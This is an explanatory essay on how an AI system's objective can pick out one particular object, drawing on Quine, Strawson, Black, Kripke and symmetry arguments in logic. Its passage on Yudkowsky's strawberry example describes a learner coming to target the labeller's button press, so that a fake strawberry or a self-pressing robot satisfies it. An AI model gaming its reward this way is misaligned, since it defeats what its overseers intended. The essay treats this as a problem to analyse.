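# How an AI system's objective can refer to one particular object or site

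## What is it for an objective to concern one particular object?

An AI system's objective is a condition that the system acts to bring about or maintain. Many objectives, such as sorting parcels, writing code that passes its tests or making diamonds, concern a kind of thing. Others concern one individual thing, such as a certain parcel, patient or building, and a perfect duplicate would not satisfy them. Philosophers of language have long studied this difference in human beliefs and wants. It matters for AI systems because they receive their objectives as words, examples or numbers, and something has to connect these to one object in the world rather than to another just like it.

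Suppose that an AI system runs a vault, working the locks and reading the cameras, and its owner has told it to keep the diamond inside, stone A, safe. Stone B, in a jeweller's safe in another city, has the same cut, weight, colour and flaws, and no instrument can tell the two apart. This example adapts a puzzle about honesty from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and adds the second stone to make it a puzzle about reference. *Consider trying the ELK contest* describes the original (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), in which an AI operates the traps that protect a diamond from a robber, somebody may tamper with the cameras, and the task is to train the AI to tell the truth about whether the diamond is gone.

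"Keep this diamond safe" is a singular objective. It concerns one particular, meaning one individual thing or place, in this case A. If a thief grinds A to dust, the objective has failed for good, and no number of stones like B can make up for it. "Make diamonds" is a general objective. It concerns a kind, and a system could measure its success by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, without tracking which stone is which. Exchanging A for B would not change the count. As a rough test, an objective is singular with respect to A if success depends on what happens to A and a duplicate in A's place would not serve as well.

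The logician W. V. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, drew this line through human wants. Somebody who wants a sloop may want a certain sloop, or may want "mere relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. Quine called the want for a certain boat relational and the want for some boat or other notional. In logical notation, where ∃x means "there is something, x, such that", the two differ in the place of one symbol. Applied to diamonds:

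- Relational: ∃x (x is a diamond, and the system acts so that x is safe)
- Notional: the system acts so that ∃x (x is a diamond, and x is safe)

Only the relational formula requires there to be some stone that the system is protecting. Quine pointed out that Spanish marks this contrast with the mood of a verb. One form of "I am looking for a dog that talks" implies that a particular talking dog exists, and the other does not. English has no such marker, so an instruction in English can be ambiguous between the two readings without anybody noticing.

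### Ways of saying which stone

A qualitative description, such as "a colourless two-carat diamond on a steel shelf in a locked room", uses only general properties and relations. It contains no names, pointing words or coordinates, so "the diamond in the Antwerp vault" is not qualitative, because it names Antwerp. A satisfier of a description is anything the description is true of. Both A and B satisfy "colourless two-carat diamond", and "ten-carat diamond on a steel shelf" may have no satisfier anywhere.

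Owners seldom talk like that. An owner is more likely to hold A up to a camera and say "guard this". Fixing what one means by pointing at a thing or presenting it is called ostension. The word "this" is an indexical, which the entry *Indexicals* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as an expression whose reference shifts from utterance to utterance. If one guard types "lock the door here" at the vault's terminal and another types it at the jeweller's, they have given orders about different doors. The encyclopedia reports that the philosopher David Kaplan distinguished pure indexicals, such as "I" and "tomorrow", from true demonstratives, such as "that" and "she". A demonstrative needs something to complete it, typically a pointing finger or shared attention. If someone says "guard that" without a gesture in a room with four stones, the system has no way to determine which stone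 is meant.

Pointing also has a physical side. When the owner holds up A, light from the stone reaches the lens, and the software files a record under the label D1. B would have produced exactly the same pixels, but B was in another city, and it is natural to think that D1 is about A because A produced the record. A causal link of this sort, from an object to a word, symbol or sensor reading, is a causal anchor. It is harder than it looks to say whether an objective can concern A through a description alone, without any such anchor.

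### From the instruction to the stone

Three links have to hold between the owner's sentence and the stone, and each can break while the others are sound:

1. The specification (the written instruction, or the examples used in training) has to give the system the intended objective.
2. The objective has to attach to the right item in the system's world model, its internal representation of its surroundings, from which it predicts and plans.
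3. That item has to correspond to the physical stone.

A specification can produce the wrong objective even when the teacher points at the right thing. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, the alignment theorist Yudkowsky imagines two people teaching an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One places objects in front of a webcam, and the other presses a button whenever a strawberry appears. The strawberry causes the button press through a chain that includes the second person's eyes, judgement and finger. If this person slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry, the button press explains the label, but no fact about strawberries does. A learner that can model the whole chain will therefore predict the labels best with the concept "whatever makes somebody press the button". A plastic strawberry, or a small robot that presses the button itself, then meets the objective.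 Yudkowsky bases the argument on how a learner would behave at the limit of ability, not on an experiment, and thinks that suitable learning algorithms might avoid the problem.

The strawberry objective is general, and a singular objective has an additional difficulty. Suppose every training example shows stone A on its shelf with the label "protect". The concepts "stone A" and "whatever lies on that shelf" then agree on every example. Only a swap could distinguish them, but a person labelling images of indistinguishable stones cannot see that a swap has happened, and would have to know the stones' history to label the images correctly.

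Whether an objective can refer to one particular object depends on what the system's world model contains. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, observes that a system's goals have to use the categories of its model, so a change in the model forces a change in how the system represents the goal. If a vault system's inventory reads "diamonds: 1", it records a quantity but no individual diamond, so "this diamond" has nothing to refer to in the inventory, however well the system understands English. Yet the owner cares about the diamond itself, not the inventory. According to *The Pointers Problem*, people care about the actual state of the world rather than their own estimate of it, but they frame what they care about in terms of the high-level objects in their own models.

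The link from the model to the world still needs to be explained. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky argues that a goal should concern the cause of the sensor data. A system that has learned to secure a pattern of pixels can succeed by putting a picture in front of its webcam. His proposal is right but insufficient for the vault. If B, the duplicate, lies on the shelf, the cause of the camera image is a real diamond. A goal about causes therefore rules out the photograph but still allows substitution, where a system meets its objective by making a different object fit the description.

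### Determining, finding and keeping hold

Three questions about the stone are easy to confuse: what makes the objective concern A rather than B, how the system finds A, and how it keeps track of A over time.

The evidence used to identify an object can differ from what makes an order concern that object. Suppose a laser has engraved a serial number on A's edge, which makes it easy to find A in a tray of stones. If a forger engraves the same number on B, the number no longer distinguishes the two stones, but the owner's order still concerns only A. At least on the natural account, this is because the owner picked out A by holding it up.

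*Pointing to a Flower* separates specifying which object is meant from keeping track of it. The essay considers how code could point to one particular flower in a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a garden. A user draws a boundary around the flower at the start, only to specify which object is meant, so the code never has to search for it. The code must then follow the flower as it moves, blooms and replaces most of its molecules, with similar flowers nearby. Tracking the same molecules fails because they turn over, tracking whatever is inside the original boundary fails when the flower moves, and tracking whatever looks the same fails when the flower wilts or a neighbour resembles it. The essay proposes following the flower's fine internal structure, such as the arrangement of its cells, which stays fairly stable over time and mostly leaves no trace on things far away. The proposal was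 not fully formal, and the essay offered no working test.

A diamond is an easier case in one respect, since it keeps its atoms. Having the same carbon atoms is therefore a decent rule for still being A. But a practical system could not apply that rule, because no camera can follow individual atoms. It would rely instead on location, appearance and an unbroken video record. Location misleads once somebody moves the stone, appearance does not rule out B, and in practice the video has gaps.

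### When a description misses

If the owner relies on a description alone, it can go wrong in three ways, according to how many satisfiers it has.

An objective may describe one particular object when no such object exists. Suppose the owner asks a system to protect "the three-carat diamond in the vault", but the diamond there, A, weighs two carats. Pärnpuu calls objectives of this sort warrantless, and gives the example of a system tasked with finding the sister of someone who has no sister. Such an objective still has content and sets the system a definite task. Quine noted that a person can hunt unicorns without hunting griffins, so the two hunts differ even though neither animal exists.

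The description may also fit several objects, as "colourless two-carat diamond" does. The obvious solution is to add detail, but this may not work in a case of reduplication, where a second object, perhaps in duplicate surroundings, fits every word too.

The worst case is a description that fits exactly one object, but the wrong one. Suppose the owner asks for "the diamond on the top shelf", meaning A, unaware that a clerk has moved A to a drawer and left a different diamond in its place. A system can count the objects that fit the description, and stop and ask if there are none or several. Here only one does, and nothing in the specification or the vault gives the system a reason to ask.

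### That stone, or whatever stone is in the vault

The order "protect the diamond in the vault" can be read in two ways, even if the description fits only stone A. On the *de re* ("about the thing") reading, the order concerns stone A, and the words "in the vault" merely help to convey which stone the owner means. On the *de dicto* ("about what is said") reading, it concerns whatever diamond is in the vault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* illustrates the ambiguity with the sentence "the shortest spy might not have been a spy". The sentence is false on the *de dicto* reading, since whoever is the shortest spy is a spy. It is true on the *de re* reading, because the person who happens to be the shortest spy could have had a different job.

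As long as A stays on its shelf, the system should act the same way on both readings. Suppose a thief then puts B on the shelf and leaves with A. On the *de re* reading, the system must try to recover A by raising the alarm, sharing the video and helping the police, and it has no duty to protect B. On the *de dicto* reading, it must guard B instead, because A is no longer in the vault. The *de dicto* order also gave it no reason to prevent the swap, provided neither diamond was damaged in the vault. In a fire, a *de re* system should get A out of the building, but under the *de dicto* order, removing A would leave no diamond in the vault for the order to apply to. The right reading depends on the owner. A museum wants its own diamond back, while a dealer who keeps one in stock might be content with B.

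One swap does not always reveal the reading, though. Suppose the order is "protect whichever diamond was in the vault at noon on Monday". If the thief swaps A for B on Monday night, this order sends the system after A, just as a *de re* order would. But if the swap happened on Sunday, the description selects B, even though the owner meant A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Propositions* classes such cases as "particularized" propositions, which are about an individual without containing it. Singular propositions have an individual as a direct constituent, and general propositions are about no individual in particular. An AI system's objective cannot contain a physical diamond, so the contrast has to be whether the objective depends on the stone itself or on a condition that the stone happens to meet.

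The two formulas for relational and notional wants differ in word order, or what logicians call scope, and Cohen (2008) remarks that the distinction appears to be nothing more. Quine thought there was more to it, because of a case involving a man he named Bernard J. Ortcutt. Ralph has glimpsed a man in a brown hat under suspicious circumstances and believes that this man is a spy. Ralph has also seen a respected member of the community at the beach and believes that this man is not a spy. Both men are Ortcutt, so whether Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy seems to depend on how Ortcutt is described. Quine concluded that the relational formula, which mentions the man under no description, makes no sense as it stands. He replaced it with a three-way relation between a believer, an object and an attribute, and extended the treatment to striving and wishing. On this analysis, Ralph believes spyhood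 of Ortcutt and also believes its absence of Ortcutt, but he doesn't contradict himself because he never combines the two beliefs.

A vault system can end up in Ralph's position. Its world model may hold one record of A from the camera and another from an auction catalogue, where A is listed as lot 14, without linking the two. If the system is told to guard the vault diamond and to ship lot 14, it may pack A for shipment. So a system with a *de re* objective may not recognise its object every time it encounters it.

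Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to have a *de re* attitude. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Sally has purely general grounds for thinking that exactly one person is at Disneyland and that whoever is there is happy. That person is Bill, whom Sally knows nothing about. Brenda, who has spied on Bill from her hotel room, seems to believe of him that he is happy, but Sally does not seem to. Some philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa, have nonetheless held that any description an object satisfies is enough for a *de re* attitude about it. Kaplan argued in 1969 that the thinker also needs a "vivid" name of the object, and that merely inferring that there must be a shortest spy does not supply one. The dispute is still open. Openshaw's *Singular Thoughts and De Re Attitude Reports* defends the requirement of acquaintance with the object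 against the common view that the way people report attitudes rules it out.

If a vault system has no camera and has only inferred that there must be a diamond inside, its objective is about A on the permissive view and about whatever fits the description on Kaplan's. Under either view, if the system stores its objective as "whatever diamond is in the vault", it will guard B the morning after the theft. The views differ only on whether it was ever guarding A.

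## Can a purely qualitative description single out one object?

A vault system with no camera, and no owner at hand to point, has only a description to tie its objective to stone A. Much then depends on the word "the". On Bertrand Russell's theory of descriptions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* presents it, "the F is G" means that there is one and only one F and that it is G. In symbols, where ∀y means "for every thing, y":

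∃x (Fx and ∀y (if Fy, then y = x) and Gx)

The first part of the formula requires at least one F, the second rules out any others, and the third requires the one F to be G. The formula contains no names or pointing words. So if F is qualitative, general words alone seem able to pick out one individual, provided the world contains exactly one F.

Russell meant the theory for statements, and copying it into an objective has bad results. "Act so that exactly one colourless two-carat diamond exists, and it is safe" gives the system a reason to destroy stone B. The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to Russell in 1950 on related grounds. A man who stands in front of the family car and says "the car will not start" is hardly informing his family that they have a car. He presupposes that they have one and uses the description to direct their attention to it. Strawson's reading is better for an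 objective because it makes uniqueness a condition for the order to make sense, not something the system has to bring about. A system that discovers a second object fitting the description should tell the owner and leave that object alone.

Both accounts require exactly one thing to fit the description. In the first chapter of *Individuals* (1959), Strawson asks whether general words can ever guarantee that.

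### A second region just like this one

Strawson started from conversations in which a speaker mentions some particular and the hearer has to know which one it is. If the thing is in view, the hearer can pick it out by perception. Otherwise, the speaker has to describe it, and any description might also fit something else. According to Bayne (2005), in *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound*, proper names don't avoid this problem, because on Strawson's view a name needs descriptions to back it up.

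Adding detail to a description doesn't rule out a duplicate. A description of stone A could mention its flaws, the scratches on its shelf, the layout of the vault and the pattern of the streets outside. Each detail excludes some rivals but is still general, so a distant region of the universe might contain a stone, shelf, vault and streets that match the whole description. *Transcendental response* (2022), a lecture handout on Strawson's chapter, uses the example of the composer Gustav Mahler. Somebody who knows Mahler only by a list of facts cannot rule out that a person on Jupiter fits the same list. But being able to say "the author of that music now playing" avoids this problem, because a duplicate symphony elsewhere is not the music in the room.

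Strawson concluded that a description of something out of sight must ultimately relate it to something perceived. Without that link, a hearer may understand the description and still not know which thing in the world it refers to. In his example, a speaker says that a man and a boy were standing by a fountain and that the man had a drink. The hearer knows which of the two drank, but could not find the man in a crowd. Strawson called this story-relative identification. Similarly, a system that receives only a written description of a diamond can tell it apart from other things in the description, but cannot tell which diamond in the world it is.

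He wrote that the universe might well repeat itself, but that people who perceive the same surroundings can still refer to one particular thing. They can agree on a reference point and on directions in space, then describe every other thing by its relation to that point. "The diamond forty kilometres north of this spot" excludes any duplicate, since a duplicate lies at a different distance or in a different direction. Dates work the same way. In the encyclopedia's example, people today can pick out James I as the man who came to the throne in 1603, counting back from the present. Each thing therefore has its own place in a single framework of space and time, centred on what the speaker perceives.

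Strawson considered whether a description such as "the first dog born at sea" needs this framework to single out one object. The description contains no name or pointing word and, barring ties, its meaning prevents it from fitting more than one dog. According to Bayne, Strawson replied that a speaker and hearer who could not connect the dog to the framework at all would have only general probability as a reason to think any such dog existed. They could add detail to rule out ties, but each added detail makes it more likely that nothing fits.

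That reply is about what the speaker and hearer can know. If one dog was the first born at sea, the description is true of that dog alone, even if nobody could ever say where or when it lived. The possibility of a duplicate shows that nobody can be certain from the description alone that only one thing fits it, but not that more than one thing does. So Strawson's argument is strong on how a hearer finds the object, but weaker on what determines which object is described. A conclusion about what determines the object would require actual duplicates, or a proof that descriptions fail in some situation.

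Bayne also worries that the framework itself may be circular. People measure distance by moving a rigid body through space, which seems to require recognising it as the same body from one moment to the next. The circle arises if that recognition depends on coordinates, since coordinates depend on measured distances. The worry doesn't look fatal, because a person or robot can watch a measuring rod continuously for a few seconds without having any coordinates yet. But it does show that a speaker who moves has to keep re-identifying places and things to maintain the framework, and that one who loses track of the reference point also loses track of everything located by it. According to the handout, Strawson argued that people must assume the framework to think about a world of particulars at all, rather than deducing it from anything more basic.

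### Two iron spheres

The identity of indiscernibles, a principle Leibniz made famous, holds that no two things can be exactly alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* distinguishes several versions, which differ in which properties count. The version that matters here holds that no two objects can share all their "pure" properties, the kind that a qualitative description uses. If this version is true, a long enough qualitative description will always distinguish an object from everything else, including its nearest double.

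Black (1952), in *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, attacked the principle of that name through a dialogue between a defender and a critic. The critic imagines a universe containing only two spheres of chemically pure iron, each a mile in diameter, with the same colour and temperature. The spheres share all their properties, including their relations. For example, each is two miles from the centre of a sphere one mile in diameter.

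Before the spheres come up, the defender argues that any two things, *a* and *b*, must differ because only *a* has the property of being identical with *a*. The critic answers that this just repeats that *a* is *a* and gives no information about *a*. The property doesn't help describe a sphere either, because "the sphere identical with *a*" is useful only to somebody who already knows which sphere *a* is, and nothing in the imagined universe settles that. "The sphere identical with this one" has the form of a description, but it singles out a sphere only through the word "this", which needs somebody there to point.

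The critic argues that the defender can't simply choose a sphere and call it *a*. Naming a spider in a garden is easy once you have caught one or described it uniquely, but merely thinking about spiders does neither. A traveller could enter the universe and name the sphere on the left Castor, but the universe would then contain a traveller and would no longer be the symmetrical one in question. Saying "the sphere that a visitor would mark first" doesn't help either, just as talking about the first daisy that a child would pick, if a child came along, doesn't distinguish any daisy now.

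The defender also appeals to distance. Each sphere is two miles from the other and not two miles from itself, so the two must differ somehow. Philosophers now call such objects weakly discernible, meaning that they stand in a relation to each other in which at least one of them does not stand to itself. This establishes that there are two spheres but gives no way of saying which is which, because the same sentence is true of both. For this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, weak discernibility does not undermine Black's counterexample to the pure version. Black's critic mentions two magnetic poles, very close together, whose combined field reveals that there are two even if nobody can examine them separately. Similarly, a scale under a closed box could show that it holds two two-carat stones without showing which of them is A.

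Black's example does not depend on the universe being so empty. His critic next imagines a universe in which everything on one side of a plane is mirrored on the other, so that Napoleon loses at Waterloo twice. The defender points out that one Napoleon would have his heart on the left and the other on the right, so the critic duplicates everything through a central point instead. This fails in three dimensions because reflection through a point also swaps left and right hands. Duplicating everything by a half turn about an axis would avoid the problem. A person in that universe could still use "the diamond in front of me" to refer to one stone, and the person's twin could use the same words to refer to the other, but any purely qualitative description that fit one stone would also fit the other.

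Defenders of the principle reply that people may really be imagining one sphere at a distance from itself, in an oddly shaped space, or one scattered object that fills two round regions. Hawley (2009), in *Identity and Indiscernibility*, calls counterexamples of this type notoriously inconclusive and offers a new response on the principle's behalf, but then argues that no response is entirely satisfactory. Robert Adams argued from nearly identical objects. If there could be two spheres that differ only by one degree in temperature, it seems there could also be two at the same temperature.

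Adams's spheres show that a description can fit only one object and still depend on a difference that is about to disappear, whether or not his own conclusion is right. While the spheres' temperatures differ, "the hotter sphere" fits exactly one of them. Once the hot sphere cools by a degree, the description fits neither, although the change would not matter to an owner who wanted that sphere kept safe.

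### Why symmetry defeats every description

Black's critic goes through proposed descriptions one at a time, but a short proof covers all of them at once. In logic, a "structure" is a collection of objects together with their properties and relations. A symmetry of a structure is a rearrangement π that sends each object to an object, reaches every object exactly once, and preserves every property and relation. For example, x is iron exactly when π(x) is iron, and x is two miles from y exactly when π(x) is two miles from π(y). In Black's universe, swapping the two spheres is a symmetry.

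The claim is that a formula without names is true of some objects if and only if it is true of the objects to which π sends them. The proof follows the way logicians build formulas from simpler ones:

1. The simplest formulas, such as "x is iron" or "x is two miles from y", keep their truth value by the definition of a symmetry. "x = y" keeps its truth value because π never sends two objects to the same place.
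2. If two formulas keep their truth values, so do their negations and the formula that joins them with "and".
3. Take "there is a z such that ...". If an object c makes this true of a, then π(c) makes it true of π(a). Conversely, π reaches every object, so anything that makes it true of π(a) is π(c) for some c, and that c makes it true of a.

Every other formula of standard first-order logic reduces to combinations of these. So if a symmetry carries a to a different object b, every formula without names that is true of a is also true of b. Russell's "exactly one thing is F" is then false for any F that fits a. Button (2014), in *Grades of Discrimination*, states the general result as a lemma and remarks that there is a good sense in which nobody can discriminate objects linked by a symmetry. (Hilary Putnam's permutation argument also rearranges objects, but Putnam's rearrangements need not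 be symmetries, and his target is the reference of a whole language.)

The proof's first step fails if the language contains names. "x is two miles from Castor" is true of Pollux and false of Castor, so swapping the spheres no longer preserves everything the language can express. One name is enough in Black's universe, since Pollux is then "the sphere that is not Castor". A finite number of names can be enough even for an infinite structure. *On the Automorphism Group of the Substructure Ordering of Finite Directed Graphs* (2022) concerns the set of all finite networks of points and arrows, ordered by which network contains which. Once the language has names for a finite number of these networks, it can define each of the others. Similarly, in Strawson's framework, a reference point and some directions suffice to locate everything else.

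A name can also be disguised as a general word. *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics* (2011) explains how to replace any name *a* with a predicate that is true only of *a*, without changing what the language can express. "Castorish", for example, would be true only of Castor but grammatically as general as "spherical". Grammar alone therefore doesn't show whether a description is qualitative. That also depends on how its words came to refer to things. If somebody introduced "Castorish" by pointing at a sphere, a description that uses the word implicitly depends on that act of pointing.

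For finite structures the result also holds in the other direction. If a structure has finitely many objects and relations, and its only symmetry is the trivial one that leaves everything in place, then every object in it has a description that fits nothing else. In principle, one can write this description by stating how many objects there are, listing every property and relation that holds among them and every one that does not, and leaving a blank for the chosen object. If another object could fill the blank, matching the list with the structure would produce a symmetry that moves the chosen object, which contradicts the assumption. *On Logically Cyclic Groups* (2014) derives this for finite groups, a kind of algebraic structure, from a more general theorem by the logician Lars Svenonius. An element of a finite group has a definition exactly when every symmetry leaves it in place.

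In an infinite structure, some elements may have no definition of their own even if the structure has no symmetry except the trivial one. The real numbers with addition and multiplication are an example. There are only as many formulas as there are whole numbers, and there are more real numbers than that, so most real numbers have no definition of their own. The converse does hold for infinite structures. If every element has a definition, the structure has no non-trivial symmetry, as *Algebraic closures and their variations* (2023) notes.

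The choice of vocabulary matters a great deal when we apply any of this to a vault. Button gives the example of a language whose only predicates are for eye colour. Anyone who treated things that are indistinguishable in that language as identical would have to conclude that at most one person has brown eyes. In *Identity and Discernibility in Philosophy and Logic*, Ladyman, Linnebo and Pettigrew treat whether a language is adequate for describing the world as a philosophical question, and what one can discriminate within that language as a mathematical one.

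The actual universe may well have no symmetry that maps stone A to stone B, since the stones have different surroundings and surely differ in a few atoms. But if the system's world model records only each stone's cut, weight, colour and flaws, and these match, then swapping the two records is a symmetry of the model. No formula in the model's terms can then single out A, even if one in the terms of physics could. An engineer can fix this by adding a field for each stone's surroundings, as long as those surroundings differ.

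### How many attributes does it take?

Perfect symmetry is rare. More often, a description fails because it fits too many things. Suppose there are 10 billion objects of the relevant sort, and the owner wants one of them. A yes/no attribute that half of the candidates have provides one bit of information, because it cuts the list in half. The base-2 logarithm of 10 billion is 33.2, so singling out one object takes about 33 bits. After 33 halvings, one or two candidates remain, so a 34th may be needed.

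That calculation assumes that somebody chose the attributes to split the remaining candidates evenly. Suppose instead that a separate coin toss decides whether each object has each attribute. Any other object then matches a given one on all k attributes with probability 1/2^k. With 34 attributes, the expected number of accidental matches among 10 billion objects is 0.58, which is too high for a system that has to guard one particular diamond. With 50 attributes, the expected number falls to 10^10/2^50, and the chance of even one false match is about one in 113,000. A fairly short paragraph could contain 50 attributes.

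This figure applies to one chosen object. Ten billion objects make about 5 × 10^19 pairs, so with the same 50 attributes we should expect about 44,000 pairs with matching descriptions. A registry that must describe every object differently would need about 66 attributes to bring the expected number of matching pairs below one. An owner who cares only about stone A can ignore matches between other objects.

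The result depends heavily on both assumptions, evenness and independence. Suppose that for each attribute nine objects in ten give the common answer. Two objects then agree on an attribute with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 instead of 0.5. Even if the attributes remain independent, a randomly chosen object has about 490,000 expected matches on all 50. Much of an ordinary description consists of uneven attributes like these. For example, "has no visible crack" is true of nearly everything in a jeweller's shop.

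The attributes of mass-produced objects are not independent. Suppose the 10 billion objects come from 10,000 product lines, with a million units in each. Each of the 50 attributes might still divide the total stock in half, but about 13 bits are enough to identify the product line, and the design determines all the remaining attributes. Red plastic, a round button and a 12-volt plug occur together because they are part of the same design. A description with all 50 attributes therefore fits a million units. The calculation that assumed independence predicted 0.000009 accidental matches, which is too low by a factor of about a hundred billion.

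The missing 20 bits must come from something that varies among the units of one line, such as wear, location or history. Two drinks cans fresh from the factory may differ by an atom, as the encyclopedia says of Pepsi cans, and then they would not be a counterexample to the identity of indiscernibles. A warehouse robot could not use that difference, because it cannot count atoms. A long random string stamped on each unit would easily supply the bits, because it does not depend on the design.

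In a world the size of the Earth, a rich qualitative description of an object with a varied history very probably fits only that object. A rich description of a new light bulb very probably fits other bulbs too, unless it includes where the bulb is or what has happened to it.

### Duplicates in a very large universe

Those estimates assumed 10 billion objects. Some cosmologists have argued that the universe contains exact duplicates of everything in our neighbourhood, which would make Strawson's possibility actual. If a region of a given size can be in only N distinguishable states, then among N + 1 such regions at least two are in the same state. This guarantees that some region has a duplicate, but not that the region containing this vault does. To conclude that the vault has a duplicate, one must also assume that the contents of distant regions vary more or less at random, with some chance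 of every state that physics allows. If such a universe is infinite, then with probability one every region has infinitely many duplicates.

The nearest match would be extremely far away. In a crude model, a cubic metre contains 10^29 sites, each either empty or occupied, which allows 2^(10^29) arrangements, or roughly 10^(3 × 10^28). One would expect to search about that many cubic metres before finding a copy of a given arrangement, so the nearest copy would be something like 10^(10^28) metres away. The observable universe is less than 10^27 metres across. The cosmologist Max Tegmark popularised estimates of this kind in 2003. Including the vault's surroundings in the description makes the nearest match more distant, because a larger region has to recur, but it doesn't eliminate the match.

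The argument is respectable, but it falls well short of evidence that stone A has a double, because each of its assumptions is open to doubt. It assumes that space is infinite, or at least far larger than N regions. Measurements show that space is very nearly flat, which fits an infinite universe but also a very large finite one. The argument also assumes that a bounded region has finitely many distinguishable states. Many physicists expect this from quantum theory, but nobody has established it for a complete theory that includes gravity. Finally, it assumes that the variation between regions is random enough. An infinite universe could be empty beyond some distance, just as an infinite sequence of numbers need not repeat any of them.

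If the conclusion is true, adding "first" or "only" to a description will not make it single out one object. With infinitely many dogs born at sea, there may be no first one, and "the only diamond with this exact pattern of flaws" describes nothing, because other diamonds share the pattern. Using "some" or "every" does not help either. Whatever the vault system does, some diamonds of this description will be safe somewhere and others will not. "Some diamond of this description is safe" is therefore always true and "every diamond of this description is safe" is always false, so neither objective gives the system a reason to lock the door.

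In practice, a description only needs to be unique within a limited region. An owner who says "the two-carat diamond on the steel shelf" is not talking about the whole universe, and a thief cannot substitute a duplicate from 10^(10^28) metres away, so the cosmological argument raises no practical problem. But something has to mark off the region, and a qualitative description of the region would have duplicates too. If the owner writes "within a hundred kilometres of here", the word "here" reintroduces the speaker's position, as Strawson thought was unavoidable. Latitude and longitude are measured from Greenwich and the equator, so they are not qualitative either.

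A system can also stay within the region without representing it, because its cameras and locks are all in one vault. Its objective might then contain only general words, and its connection to those cameras and locks would direct its efforts to A. If someone moved the same software to the vault's distant double, it would protect the other stone.

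## If a description fits exactly one thing, is it the thing that was meant?

The owner's description may fit exactly one diamond within the vault system's reach even though the owner meant a different one. This happened with the order to protect "the diamond on the top shelf" after a clerk had moved stone A to a drawer. Philosophers have argued over such cases mostly in connection with proper names. If the owner names stone A "Alpha" and writes "keep Alpha safe", something has to make "Alpha" refer to A rather than B. Descriptivism is the view that a name refers to whatever uniquely fits the description the speaker associates with it.

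Philosophers usually trace the view to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. In *Naming and Necessity*, the text of his 1970 Princeton lectures, the logician Saul Kripke rejects it but first concedes that the case for it is strong. Nobody alive can point at Napoleon, so a speaker who has to explain whom the name refers to will give a description, such as "the French emperor who lost at Waterloo". Descriptions also explain how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" could be a discovery. Both names refer to Venus, so if a name meant only the object it names, the sentence would be as uninformative as "Hesperus is Hesperus". It is informative if the names abbreviate "the star we see in the evening" and "the star we see in the morning". The view also explains why "Vulcan does not exist" makes sense although there is no such planet. On this view, the sentence means that nothing fits the description astronomers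 gave of a planet inside Mercury's orbit.

Any single description is a weak basis for a name. If "Aristotle" means "the teacher of Alexander", then it is true by definition that Aristotle taught Alexander, yet historians could discover that he didn't. John Searle in 1958 and P. F. Strawson in 1959 therefore tied each name to a cluster of descriptions. The name refers to whatever satisfies enough of them, so a speaker can be wrong about a few and still refer to the same thing. Kripke compares this to a vote in which some properties may count more than others, and he is surprised that Strawson counts them all equally.

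The object that fits most of the descriptions may not be the one the speaker meant. Suppose the owner's file on Alpha lists five facts: the stone is colourless, weighs two carats, has a feather-shaped flaw, came from a mine in Botswana and once belonged to the owner's grandmother. If a clerk copied the last three from the file of another colourless stone, C, then C satisfies four of the five and A only two. If each fact gets an equal vote, the owner's word "Alpha" refers to C, even if the owner has kept A in a box marked "Alpha" for years.

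### Gödel and Schmidt

The only thing many people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke asks his audience to imagine that a man named Schmidt actually did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. The description "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" would then fit exactly one person, Schmidt. So if descriptivism is right, these people are talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thinks it obvious that they are talking about Gödel and have a false belief about him.

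The lecture handout *Kripke against descriptivism* presents the argument as two premises: descriptivism implies that "Gödel" in this story refers to Schmidt, and "Gödel" in fact refers to Gödel. A determined descriptivist could reject the second premise because it is a judgement about an invented case. Real cases are harder to dismiss. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the axioms for the natural numbers, but Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first and that Peano said so in a footnote. If descriptivism were true, a student who wrote "Peano discovered the axioms" would be stating a trivial truth about Dedekind, but the student has plainly made a mistake about Peano.

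Speakers may also know too little about a person to describe them uniquely. Most people can say only that Cicero was a famous Roman orator, and they may describe Richard Feynman as "a physicist or something". Those descriptions fit many people, but Kripke holds that such speakers still refer to Cicero and Feynman. A name can refer to someone even if everything the speaker believes about that person is true of nobody. Kripke reports that biblical scholars think Jonah was a real prophet but regard nearly everything in the Book of Jonah as legend.

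A descriptivist might answer that speakers mean "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof". Kripke replies that this is circular if everybody does it. People attribute the proof to Gödel only if they already refer to Gödel when they say "Gödel proved it", and none of them would have an independent way of doing so. A set of records can easily have the same fault. If the auction catalogue describes lot 14 as "the stone that the inventory calls Alpha", and the inventory describes Alpha as "lot 14 in the catalogue", the two documents agree but don't pick out any stone.

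Searle gave a more careful version of the answer in 1983. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), he counted everything a speaker associates with "Einstein", including "the individual whom others in my community call 'Einstein'", and said that this description could outweigh the speaker's mistaken ones. On this account, a speaker who thinks Einstein invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein, which is the right result. But the account works only if some of those other people refer to Einstein in another way.

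### From a baptism to the present speaker

In place of descriptivism, Kripke offered what he called a better picture, not a theory. A name starts with a baptism, as when parents name a baby or an astronomer points at a star and names it. People who were there use the name in front of others, who pass it on in turn. *Kripke's theory of reference*, another lecture handout, condenses this into a condition: a use of a name refers to an object if and only if it is the last member of a chain of properly linked uses that begins with a baptism of that object. A guard who has only heard colleagues mention Alpha can therefore ask where Alpha is without knowing what it looks like or even that it is a diamond.

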